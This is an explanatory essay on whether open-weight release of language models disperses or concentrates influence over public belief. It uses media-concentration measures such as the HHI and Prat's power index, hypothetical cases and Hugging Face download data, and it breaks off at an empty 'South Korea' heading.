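# Does releasing AI models openly reduce or increase the concentration of influence over public belief?

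## The question and the argument on each side

Developers release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two ways. Some keep a model on computers they control and let people use it through a website, an app or a paid connection for other companies' software. Others publish the model as files that anyone can copy, run on their own hardware and alter. Anthropic offers its Claude models only in the first way, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published models, and Google does both.

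People ask AI models about taxes, wars and candidates, and whoever decides how a model answers has some influence over what those people believe. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how releasing models openly affects that influence. Some argue that it spreads control over the answers among everyone who downloads a copy. Others argue that it shifts control to the developers whose models people copy most and to the firms that offer those copies to users.

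### What a developer publishes

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe how its parts fit together in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Engineers design the architecture, which is the set of rules for passing information through the model. The weights are numbers set during training, and they encode whatever the model has learned about language, history or politics. Training usually starts with a very large general collection of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and continues on narrower material that shapes how the model responds to requests (post-training). The information that determines how the model answers a question about a tax reform is spread across the weights, so an inspector can't look it up in a file.

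A model whose weights others can download and run is an open-weight model. Once people build on it, it is also a base model, and the versions they make from it are derivatives. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do several things with them:

- **Run the model**, on a laptop, a university cluster or a rented server, without the developer seeing the questions.
- **Fine-tune it**, which means continuing the training on examples of one's own so that the weights shift. A few thousand sample answers in a house style would be typical material.
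- **Compress it**, by storing each weight less precisely or cutting parts out, so that it fits on cheaper machines.
- **Distil it**, by collecting its answers to many questions and training another, usually smaller, model on them.
- **Add a system prompt**, a standing instruction placed ahead of every conversation, which users normally never see.

Only some of this depends on open release. Distillation uses a model's answers rather than its weights, so people can distill closed models too. A company renting access to a closed model can usually write its own system prompt. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, though on narrower terms and within limits the developer sets. Downloading the weights frees users from those limits, and the developer cannot recall a copy.

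"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves "open-source" for AI systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer need not release all the data, because privacy and copyright law often let it train on material that it may not share, such as medical records, according to the FAQ in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not because they lacked required components or had incompatible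 licences.

Someone who has only a model's weights can change its answers to political questions, but cannot check which texts produced those answers or retrain the model without those texts.

### One answer on its way to a reader

Suppose a small country is debating whether to bring back conscription, and a woman there asks the AI assistant on her phone whether it should. Several different kinds of parties could influence the answer she reads.

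The developer is the first to influence how a model treats conscription. If most of the pretraining text comes from countries with volunteer armies, the model may treat a volunteer army as normal and conscription as needing justification. In post-training, the developer might then reward answers that list arguments on both sides without making a recommendation, or answers that decline to discuss the subject.

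A modifier, which is a person or organisation, then changes the base model. For example, a newspaper publisher might fine-tune the model on the paper's archive to improve its command of the national language. If the archive holds twenty years of editorials against conscription, the model's answers may shift against conscription, whether or not anyone at the paper wanted that. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may improve the model's grammar without changing the political leanings the developer gave it.

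A host stores a model's files or runs the model for others. Stoltz and colleagues point out that the main repositories, including Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, belong to commercial enterprises. A host can decline to list a version, or feature one compressed copy over another. If it also runs the model, it can filter the output.

The distributor offers the model to users, in this example through an assistant app. It might write a system prompt that requires neutrality on national politics and limits answers to eighty words, and the limit alone could make the model leave out the argument about cost. The distributor may also have the model consult search results before answering, in which case somebody has chosen which newspapers the model can draw on.

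Finally, the phone maker sets the default assistant, the one that opens when the reader holds down the side button if she hasn't chosen another. This lets the phone maker determine whose answer she sees without changing the answer itself.

Whoever controls the answer she gets has only a chance to influence what she believes, because she may not believe the answer or may ask her brother, who served.

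Dragomir (2026), in *Who Owns the Answer*, traces a similar question from a citizen about a government decision, and finds that one company may own the interface, another the model and a third the cloud servers, while media partners supply the source material. A single firm can also fill most of these roles at once. Dragomir notes that many products may run on a small set of models, so the number of brands on the screen is a poor guide to how many parties controlled the answer.

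### Influence over belief as a separate kind of power

German constitutional law calls the influence at stake here *Meinungsmacht*. Helberger (2020), in *The Political Power of Platforms*, translates this as "opinion power" and defines it as the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. She adds "systemic opinion power", the power to make other players in a democracy dependent and so to influence them. A social network that newspapers cannot do without has this systemic power as well as the ordinary kind that newspapers have. *Dealing with opinion power in the platform world* presents opinion power as the democratic reason for dispersing media power, and finds that media concentration law, the traditional tool for doing so, does not fit platforms in its current form.

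Market power is distinct from influence over public belief. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from them and still shape answers in thousands of products. Dragomir argues that media markets can be economically competitive even when all the available voices depend on the same interests. Kapoor and colleagues also treat market concentration separately from who decides how models behave, and they doubt that open models will reduce concentration in the markets for computing and chips.

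Influence over belief is also separate from a model's capability and accuracy. A middling model that opens with a phone's side button may inform more people than a brilliant one that requires an account. Dragomir describes an assistant that correctly summarises what parliament passed yesterday but cites only the government's press release, so the reader hears from only one side.

People most often confuse concentration of influence with misuse. Much of the debate over open models concerns scams, cyberattacks and disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues assess these harms by asking how much risk an open model adds to what closed models and web search already allow. Concentration instead depends on how many parties hold influence and in what shares. A propagandist who builds a popular derivative of an open model does harm, but also adds to the number of parties holding influence. So a finding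 that open release disperses influence would not settle whether release is a good idea.

### The case that release spreads influence

Kapoor and colleagues give the argument its best-known published form. Developers of closed models, they write, decide unilaterally what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model, and this is a weighty decision because models increasingly stand between people and information. With an open model the developer makes the initial choice, but others can modify the model and choose differently. More people therefore get to draw the line. Spelled out as a claim about public belief, the argument needs four premises:

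1. Release puts copies of the model under many people's control.
2. Those people change the model's answers on contested matters.
3. Their versions reach an audience.
4. Without the release, fewer controllers would have served that audience.

If all four hold, release leaves influence over public belief in more hands than it would otherwise have been.

The least contested part of the argument is that open release puts copies of a model under many people's control. Downloaders can pass the files on, and by default the developer does not see what they do with them. The skill required and the cost of computing still keep many people out, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

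The published argument concerns what those people can do, so it is less clear whether they actually change the answers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft discharge letters has no reason to change how it answers questions about conscription. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) gives some reason to expect more changes. "Alignment" here means the training that teaches a model which responses are acceptable. Redoing it costs far less than building a model from nothing, especially with methods that adjust only a small part of the weights. Peter suggests that doctors could align a model to give sound information on vaccines, and governments could do the same for voting rules. As a precedent, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's model with its censorship trained out.

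An altered model can change beliefs only if people use it, and reaching an audience is harder than altering the model. Peter concedes that serving a large public takes costly infrastructure, which a coalition of doctors is unlikely to have.

The comparison with a world without the release is easy to overlook, and it can reverse the result. Suppose ten newspapers run chatbots on closed models from four developers and, for simplicity, that the developers decide the substance of the political answers. A good free model then appears, and all ten papers switch to it. If each paper works out its own political answers, control passes from four parties to ten, but if none of them changes the model's answers, it passes to one. The release and the number of copies are the same in both cases. The "monolithic view" that Kapoor and colleagues attribute to closed models is specific to each developer, so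 several closed developers produce several such views.

### The case that release gathers influence

The opposing argument accepts that open release multiplies the copies of a model, but holds that influence depends on two scarcer things, the base model those copies share and the means of reaching users. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says that releasing a model's weights spreads control over its use, but that smaller organisations will rely on established companies' models, which may entrench those companies further.

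The argument about base models starts with cost. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million at early-2024 rental prices, far more than most newspapers or civic groups can afford, so most people who want their own model start with someone else's. They inherit whatever they do not notice and remove. Peter grants that alignment is applied after pretraining, which has already shaped much of the output. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that when a developer publishes weights without data or code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream".

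Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, use the term "value-encoding power" for creators' ability to decide which values go into a model through its training data, alignment and terms of use. Publishing the model does not undo those decisions. Their example is DeepSeek's model, which users found would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI and Democracy*, a Council of Europe study, that every journalistic or campaigning tool built on a model is liable to reinforce the inequalities the model reflects. They add that the tools can also introduce their own biases. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that the most widely adopted open models will determine which cultural assumptions get built in and which countries' companies set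 the technical defaults.

At least one government appears to agree that releasing a model's weights does not mean giving up the influence that comes with it. The United States' *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and says such models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards.

The argument about the route to users would hold even if people modifying the models rewrote every political answer. People reach AI through phones, search pages and messaging services, and the owners of those services choose which modified version to offer. Open weights may even increase these owners' influence. A messaging company that licenses a closed model has to follow the developer's rules on political content. If it uses free weights instead, it can shape the answers as it likes without the developer's approval, so one company influences them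 instead of two. Kaffee and Longpre add that the people who compress and repackage models, a less visible group, increasingly determine which models ordinary developers can practically use.

The two arguments are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest. At the 2026 VivaTech conference in Paris, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that a wide diversity of assistants matters as much as a pluralistic press, according to the start-up news site Maddyness. He said the only way to get that diversity was a single free foundation model on which anyone could build an assistant suited to their own language, values and political views. This is the argument that open release disperses influence, but the proposal would also have everyone build on the same model. Whether it would spread influence depends on how much that model still shapes the finished assistants' answers, and on who gets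 to distribute those assistants to readers.

The developer of an open model has a different kind of influence from the developer of a closed one, even if many of its choices persist in versions that others adapt. A closed model's developer can change the model's answer on conscription immediately for every user, perhaps in the week of the vote. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot change the copies already in use, so it has to release a new version and hope that the newspapers, hosts and apps using the old one adopt it.

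## How concentration of influence over belief is measured

Economists developed several measures of concentration for markets in ordinary goods. Applying them to public belief requires deciding what counts as a share of influence and who gets credit when one company's app runs on another company's model.

### Counting the players

The best-known measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, expressed as a fraction. A monopoly scores 1, two equal firms score 0.5, and a hundred equal firms score 0.01. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 60% of the market adds 0.36 to the index and a firm with 6% adds only 0.0036. Competition authorities usually use percentages instead of fractions, which puts the index on a scale up to 10,000.

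Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of players, or the number of equal-sized players that would produce the same HHI. Suppose three AI assistants hold 60%, 25% and 15% of a market. The HHI is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, and the effective number is about 2.2, so the market's concentration is closer to that of two equal assistants than three.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, measures inequality. It is the average gap between the shares of two players picked at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all players have equal shares and close to 1 if one player among many has nearly everything. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, apply both measures to downloads of open models and find that concentration fell for some years, then rose again in 2025. They note that the HHI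 emphasises the market leaders, while the Gini coefficient covers all participants equally.

The HHI and the Gini coefficient can move in opposite directions. Suppose the three assistants fall to 50%, 20% and 10% of the market, and twenty newcomers take 1% each. The HHI falls from 0.445 to 0.302 because the leader has shrunk, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.70 because the market now includes twenty assistants that are tiny compared with the leader. Two assistants with half the market each have a Gini coefficient of 0, even though the public hears from only two sources. The HHI is therefore the better guide of the two to who controls what people are told.

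But it is still a poor measure of influence, because it depends entirely on which shares go into it. Market shares cover one market at a time, such as newspapers or television, but people get their information from several. Market shares also leave out what else each person reads or watches.

### Attention share

Andrea Prat's *Media Power* (2018) proposes a measure of a media organisation's power, defined as its ability to make voters take electoral decisions they would not take if reporting were unbiased. An earlier draft (2015) explains why the usual measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is inadequate. On a scale from 0 to 1, American radio had an HHI of about 0.05, television stations 0.03 and daily newspapers 0.02, and the US Department of Justice at the time called any market below 0.15 unconcentrated. Yet many voters got their political news from a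 handful of television networks, however many newspapers were available.

Prat therefore starts by dividing each person's attention among the news sources she follows. If she follows four, each gets a quarter of her attention, or a share proportional to the time she spends on it where the data include time. A source's attention share is the average of these individual shares over the whole population.

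*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of an imaginary country of 20 million people. Ten million of them get all their news from one television channel, TV1. Another five million split their time equally between a second channel, TV2, and a newspaper. The last five million split theirs equally among TV2, another newspaper and two websites. Both channels have ten million viewers, so their ratings are equal. But TV1 has all the attention of half the country, an attention share of 50%. TV2 has half the attention of one quarter of the country and a quarter of the attention of another quarter, a share of 18.75%.

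Ofcom, the British media regulator, uses a related measure called "share of references". It asks people which news sources they use and how often, adds up all the mentions, and calculates the percentage that goes to each title or provider. Unlike with attention share, a person who uses ten sources counts ten times as much as a person who uses one. In Prat's imaginary country, if people used every source equally often, TV1 and TV2 would each get 25% of the references, and the figures would not show TV1's hold on its audience.

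### The worst-case power index

To turn attention share into a measure of power, Prat asks how large an election defeat an owner could reverse under the conditions most favorable to that owner.

Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give the short version of the derivation. Two candidates, A and B, are standing, and with unbiased reporting B would get a share *s* of the votes. An owner with attention share *a* puts all its outlets behind A. In the worst case this wins over a fraction *a* of the electorate, including that fraction of B's supporters, so B is left with (1 − *a*)*s*. The owner can just force a tie when

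(1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2.

Solving for *s* gives 1/(2(1 − *a*)), the largest vote share the owner can bring down to a tie. B's lead over A at that point would have been 2*s* − 1, which works out as

power = *a* / (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1.

An owner with a third of all attention has a score of 0.5 and could turn a 75–25 defeat into a draw, while an owner with half has a score of 1 and could decide any election.

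The index rests on deliberately extreme assumptions. The owner cares only about the election result, not profit or reputation. Voters take the news at face value and stay with a source after it becomes biased. Other outlets carry on as before. Prat chose these assumptions because researchers can't observe most of what a realistic estimate would need, such as owners' motives or voters' ability to spot bias. The index is therefore an upper bound, and a high score doesn't mean the owner uses its power or even wants to.

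This simple formula also assumes that each voter remembers one news item, picked at random from everything her sources report. A voter who remembers more can be easier to mislead. Suppose she follows four sources, one of which has been captured and reports only good news about A. In the three honest sources, 60% of the items favour B. Of all the items she sees, 55% then favour A (a quarter from the captured source, plus 40% of the remaining three quarters). She votes for A with a probability of 55% if she remembers one item, but with certainty if she remembers everything and goes by the majority. Prat therefore also calculates a stricter worst case, in which each group of voters has whichever kind of memory helps the owner more. This version has no simple formula and needs a computer to solve. On American data from 2012, it gave scores roughly twice as high but ranked the owners almost identically,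 so the simple version is usually enough for comparisons.

A more serious objection is that most voters aren't so gullible. In the published discussion of Kennedy and Prat's paper, the economist Andrea Ichino said the worst-case scenario might be implausible. The formula can allow for this by assuming that only a fraction ν of voters are naive and the rest are immune to manipulation. The index then becomes ν*a* / (1 − ν*a*).

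Nobody knows ν precisely. Prat tries to infer it from research on Fox News, the American cable channel. One study estimated that the channel's arrival in a town raised the Republican vote by up to 0.7 percentage points. Given the channel's attention share of about 16%, that fits an electorate in which 8.5% of voters are naive. Even with so few naive voters, its owner, News Corp, would have had about a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election, judging by the margins of the previous fifty years. But another study of the same channel implies that more than 80% of voters are naive, and research on newspapers has found no such effect. A decent survey can measure attention share, but the effect of that attention on votes is uncertain by a factor of about ten, even for a channel as heavily studied as Fox News.

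### Which news owners score highest

Kennedy and Prat applied the power index to a 2017 survey in which more than 72,000 people in 36 countries said which news sources they had used in the past week. They grouped outlets by owner, so that Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* counted as one. The table shows the five highest scores, with two American companies for comparison. The index assumes that every voter is naive.

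| Owner | Country | People reached | Attention share | Power index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Taiwan | 45% | 26% | 0.35 |
| BBC | United Kingdom | 79% | 25% | 0.34 |
| MediaCorp | Singapore | 83% | 22% | 0.29 |
| ORF | Austria | 86% | 22% | 0.28 |
| Tamedia | Switzerland | 80% | 21% | 0.27 |
| News Corp | United States | 46% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Facebook | United States | 52% | 6% | 0.06 |

In the average country, the top organisation had an attention share of about 12% and a power index of 0.15. Television dominated the top three places in the 36 countries. Those places were held by 88 different organisations, of which 72 were mainly broadcasters, 12 were mainly print and only 4 were pure internet companies.

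The two American rows show why reach is a misleading measure of influence. Facebook reached more people than News Corp but scored about half as high, because its users also followed many other sources. LSE Business Review's *Information inequality makes voters vulnerable to manipulation* (2018) attributes Rupert Murdoch's first place among American news owners to a large audience that uses few other sources.

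Kennedy and Prat also calculated the HHI from attention shares instead of market shares. The United Kingdom scored 0.13 and the United States 0.03. Neither market is concentrated by the standards of competition policy, although in the worst case the BBC could have overturned a lead of 34 percentage points. Kennedy and Prat conclude that the HHI misses the risk of manipulation even when based on attention. It describes a whole market, while the danger may lie in one large player whose competitors are all small. So it makes sense to look at the HHI and the largest player's share together.

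The ranking of owners is more reliable than the scores. The BBC's index was 0.34 in the online survey but 0.65 in a face-to-face survey Ofcom carried out a year earlier, and News Corp's was 0.12 online but 0.22 in an American telephone survey from 2012. Online panels attract people who use the internet more and follow more news, which tends to lower the large broadcasters' shares of attention and raise those of internet sources. The ranking is probably out of date too. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the same survey series, 54% of people now get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television, 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps, and 10% from AI chatbots.

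### Who gets credit for a derivative's audience

Kennedy and Prat could group outlets by owner because newspaper ownership is usually a matter of record. But ownership records don't show which developer's open-weight model a newspaper uses for its chatbot, because the developer need not own any part of the paper.

Broadcasting has a similar problem, because three British channels, ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5, get their news from one company, ITN, which is a wholesale provider in much the same sense as a base model. When regulators reviewed 21st Century Fox's bid for the broadcaster Sky in 2017, they used attention shares that counted ITN as a single provider, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They also noted that the three channels had separate editorial control, so the single figure overstated how far one party decided the content. Ofcom has since proposed keeping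 a rule about who supplies ITV's news, saying it guarantees some plurality among wholesale providers.

Kennedy and Prat count Google News, an aggregator that writes no articles, as an independent source because it could change its algorithm to favour certain stories. One could instead credit its audience to the newspapers it links to.

Longpre and colleagues face the same choice with downloads. If someone downloads a volunteer group's compressed version of a Meta model, the download can count towards the group or towards Meta. Longpre and colleagues call both choices valid and credit the base model's developer in some of their analyses. That may be good enough for downloads, but the two rules correspond to opposite answers in the dispute over open release, because crediting the distributor assumes that the modified model keeps none of the developer's stance on contested matters, and crediting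 the developer assumes that it keeps all of it.

A more neutral rule splits the audience between the base model's developer and whoever deploys the derivative. The developer's share is set by pass-through, written *p*, which is the fraction of the base model's stance that remains in the derivative. If a newspaper's chatbot has 1% of the audience and *p* is 0.7, the developer gets credit for 0.7% and the newspaper for 0.3%. The two simple rules are the cases where *p* is 0 or 1. Experimenters can estimate *p* by asking a base model and its derivatives the same contested questions and comparing the answers.

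Pass-through, *p*, seems to somewhat overstate the developer's control. It doesn't distinguish a newspaper whose editors examined the model's answer on conscription and decided to keep it from one that never checked, although in the first case the editors arguably control the answer. The developer also can't revise an answer in copies of the model already in use.

### Three hypothetical releases

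The following cases use made-up shares for illustration. They are shares of the attention people give to AI assistants, and each distributor makes its own modifications.

Case A starts with the market described earlier, in which three closed assistants hold 60%, 25% and 15% and the HHI is 0.445. A developer with no assistant of its own then releases an open model. Twenty distributors build on it and win 1% each, and the closed assistants fall to 50%, 20% and 10%. The closed assistants contribute 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30 to the new HHI. The developer of the open model gets 0.2*p*, and each distributor keeps 0.01(1 − *p*). The total is

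HHI = 0.30 + 0.04*p*² + 0.002(1 − *p*)².

The HHI is 0.302 if the distributors completely replace the developer's stance and 0.34 if they change nothing. Both are well below the 0.445 without release, so in this case release disperses influence even if all twenty assistants repeat the base model's answers word for word. This is because the public still gains one new source of answers, which takes share from a dominant one.

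In case B, closed assistants hold 50%, 20% and 10% from the start, and four smaller organisations with 5% each run models they trained independently. The HHI is 0.30 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.31. A good open model then appears, and all four organisations switch to it to save the cost of training their own. Nobody's audience changes. The developer of the shared model now gets 0.2*p*, and each of the four keeps 0.05(1 − *p*), so

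HHI = 0.30 + 0.04*p*² + 0.01(1 − *p*)².

This exceeds the original 0.31 whenever *p* is above 0.4. With full pass-through it reaches 0.34, and four independent voices have become one.

Case C repeats case A with one change: the market leader releases the open model. The leader keeps 50% through its own assistant and gains 0.2*p* through the twenty distributors. The HHI becomes

HHI = (0.5 + 0.2*p*)² + 0.05 + 0.002(1 − *p*)².

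With no pass-through, the HHI is 0.302, as in case A. With full pass-through, the leader controls 70% of the answers and the HHI rises to 0.54, much higher than before the release. The break-even point is near *p* = 0.64.

| | HHI before | After, *p* = 0 | After, *p* = 0.5 | After, *p* = 1 | Concentration rises if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: outsider releases, closed assistants lose users | 0.445 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.340 | never |
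| Case B: outsider releases, independent models disappear | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.313 | 0.340 | *p* > 0.40 |
| Case C: market leader releases | 0.445 | 0.302 | 0.411 | 0.540 | *p* > 0.64 |

The HHI alone makes case C look better than it is. The leader had a 60% share before the release and returns to 60% when *p* reaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.64, the leader has more influence than before the release, but the HHI is lower because the leader's closed rivals have lost share to many small distributors. For someone who worries mainly about one company's power, 0.5 is the more relevant threshold.

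The break-even point in case B has a general form. Suppose *n* equal distributors together hold a share *S* of the market, each with an independent model. They contribute *S*²/*n* to the HHI. After they move to one shared base, the developer contributes *S*²*p*² and the distributors together contribute *S*²(1 − *p*)²/*n*. Concentration rises if

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/*n* > 1/*n*.

Multiplying by *n* and expanding the square gives (*n* + 1)*p*² > 2*p*, and therefore

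*p* > 2/(*n* + 1).

Whether concentration rises does not depend on the market share *S*. With two distributors, it rises only if more than two thirds of the base model's stance survives. The threshold is 0.4 with four distributors, 0.18 with ten, and just under 0.10 with twenty. The more independent models a shared base replaces, the less of its stance has to survive to leave the public with fewer effective sources. Below the threshold, the HHI falls slightly because two parties now influence the answers each audience gets, instead of one.

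If pass-through is complete, cases A and B both end with closed assistants at 50%, 20% and 10% and one open model behind the remaining 20%. That result is an improvement in case A and a loss in case B because people would have used different assistants without the release. Even an accurate count of the assistants that run on open models therefore cannot show whether a release reduces or increases concentration. The effect also depends on how much of the base model's stance survives modification and on whether the developer releasing it already has a large audience.

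The alternative is also the hardest of these to observe. For example, when Kennedy and Prat asked how concentrated media would be without public broadcasters, they had to guess where the audiences would go. They assumed that each broadcaster's audience would move to private outlets in proportion to those outlets' existing shares. Under that assumption, the HHI rises from 0.05 to 0.11 in Germany but falls from 0.13 to 0.08 in the United Kingdom. A different assumption could change either result.

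### What the arithmetic leaves out

The three cases treat every answer as equally persuasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly assumes that equal time with any source yields equal information, because no systematic evidence supports a better assumption. If the leading assistant in case A were instead twice as persuasive as the others, its 50% of attention after the release would give it two thirds of the influence.

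The cases also cover only assistants, and people have other sources. Suppose assistants supply a tenth of what people learn about public affairs. An assistant with 60% of that market then has 6% of total attention, and a worst-case power index of 0.06. Full pass-through in case C would raise its share of total attention to 7%, a much less alarming change than the rise in HHI from 0.445 to 0.54. The company's share would be larger if it also owned a popular search engine or social network, since an owner's attention shares add up across platforms. People who use several sources can also compare them. An assistant that handles one in five of everybody's questions has the same attention share as one that handles all the questions of one person in five, but the people who rely on the second assistant for everything have nothing to check its answers against.

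Finally, the HHI counts two developers as two sources even if their models give the same answers. In case A with no pass-through, the HHI after the release is 0.302. If the assistants with 50% and 20% shares took identical stances, it would be more accurate to count them as one source with 70%, and the HHI would be 0.502, higher than before the release. Prat's model can handle like-minded media owners in the same way, by adding their shares together, but he leaves this out because deciding which independent owners are like-minded is subjective. Judging this is somewhat easier with language models, since anyone can ask two of them the same question and compare the answers.

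## Who builds on open models

The first premise of the argument that open release disperses influence is that it puts copies of a model under many people's control. Testing this premise requires counting both the people and organisations that modify an open model and publish the result, and the different base models they start from. If a thousand newspapers each run their own copy of the same model, each controls its copy, but they all rely on one base model.

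Nearly all the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for publishing open models. Anyone with an account can upload a model to its own page, called a repository, and the site counts downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

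The premise holds easily on a simple count of models, but hardly anyone uses most of them. Of the 2.96 million repositories, about 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of downloads. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories, but far fewer accounts are responsible for most downloads. In another analysis, Hugging Face attributes 80% of all downloads to the 50 most downloaded individuals and organisations.

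### How concentration fell and rose again

Longpre and colleagues compiled the longest record. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Because raw download counts are noisy, they counted only one download per user per day, so that a program fetching the same file every hour would not count 24 times. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

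They then counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Old software keeps downloading old models long after people have stopped using them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M when it is tested. The one-year filter removes these downloads, but it also removes real use of older models. If a newspaper uses the same model for three years, the filter excludes its downloads after the first year.

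Longpre and colleagues chart each developer's share of downloads over time. They credit a derivative model's downloads to the developer of its base model, which treats that developer's influence as passing fully to the derivative.

Downloads were highly concentrated in 2021. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of them, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. The paper gives concentration indices (HHIs) of about 0.3 and 0.6, one for countries and the other for developers. The 0.3 is presumably for developers, because grouping developers by country can only raise the index.

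Concentration fell after the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images. Thousands of people made small add-ons for it, many to imitate a particular artistic style. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20% to more than 50%, even when downloads are credited to base models. The HHI, a measure of concentration, dropped most steeply in early 2024. It began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, together accounted for 14% of the past year's downloads.

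Much of this dispersal took place among models that generate images, which don't answer questions about political issues such as conscription. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, only 22% of downloads were for models that generate text. The figures for the whole site are therefore fairly weak evidence of how many parties control written answers.

In the same sample, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Volunteer communities' share rose from almost nothing to nearly 10%. Universities stayed at about 9% and non-profits at about 5%. Advocates of open release often have institutions in mind, such as the medical associations in Peter's example, but those groups did not gain share.

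### The repackagers

Part of the companies' decline comes from people downloading compressed copies of their models that others have published. Each download is counted towards the account that published the file, so these downloads count towards whoever compressed the model.

Copies of open models that have been converted to suit particular programs or computers, and often compressed, have become very popular. Three accounts that specialise in them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received more than 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. The first alone had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) or Qwen (4.6%) had through their own accounts. Demand for these copies grew as models got larger. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median only rose from 326 million to 406 million, so a minority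 of users with powerful hardware account for most of the growth.

It isn't clear whether repackagers should count as separate influences on what the public reads. Longpre and colleagues compare their role to that of cloud providers. But someone who compresses a model usually wants its answers to stay the same, so counting every repackager separately would make influence through open models look more dispersed than it is.

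Repackagers can also hide the base model from the people who build on it. Hugging Face names Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Unsloth is a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, many of them Qwen's. Someone who modifies one of these copies is one step further from the organisation that chose the training data.

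The training data has also become harder to inspect. In 2022, 79% of downloads were for models whose training data was disclosed and available. By 2025, about 39% were.

### Which models people start from

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models released since ChatGPT. A repository qualifies if its publisher has tagged one of those models as its parent and it has more than five downloads. The report excludes copies that someone has only converted to run on a personal computer, so its count is closer to the number of times somebody changed a model. Leaving out these copies and image models helps show which base models matter for written answers.

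By this measure, a single base has usually dominated, though not always the same one. The French company Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Qwen's and Meta's shares alone put the HHI for that month at at least 0.49, so the effective number of bases was about two.

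Qwen held at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025 through February 2026, though February may have been an unusually good month because Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 series then. Qwen also leads in downloads. By March 2026 people had downloaded its models 942 million times, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had 128 million in January, just ahead of Mistral.

Much of Qwen's lead comes from small models. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Among the largest models (over 250 billion parameters), DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Model size matters for influence because a hobbyist can fine-tune a small model at home, while a company serving the public may prefer a large one.

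The pattern continued through the summer, and by August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta's models, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, a steady rate that didn't depend on new releases. Hugging Face concludes that Qwen has become "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt.

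Data on use, as opposed to downloads, gives a different ranking. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection, and it measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten most used open models each month:

- DeepSeek's models handled as much as 75.6% of these tokens in June 2025, but only 31.1% by January 2026.
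- Meta fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August, which means that none of its models made the top ten.
- Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones, released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% a month later.

On OpenRouter, users moved between developers within months. Switching is easy there because a customer only has to request a different model. But a publisher that has fine-tuned Qwen on its archive would have to repeat the fine-tuning to move to another base model.

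### South Korea

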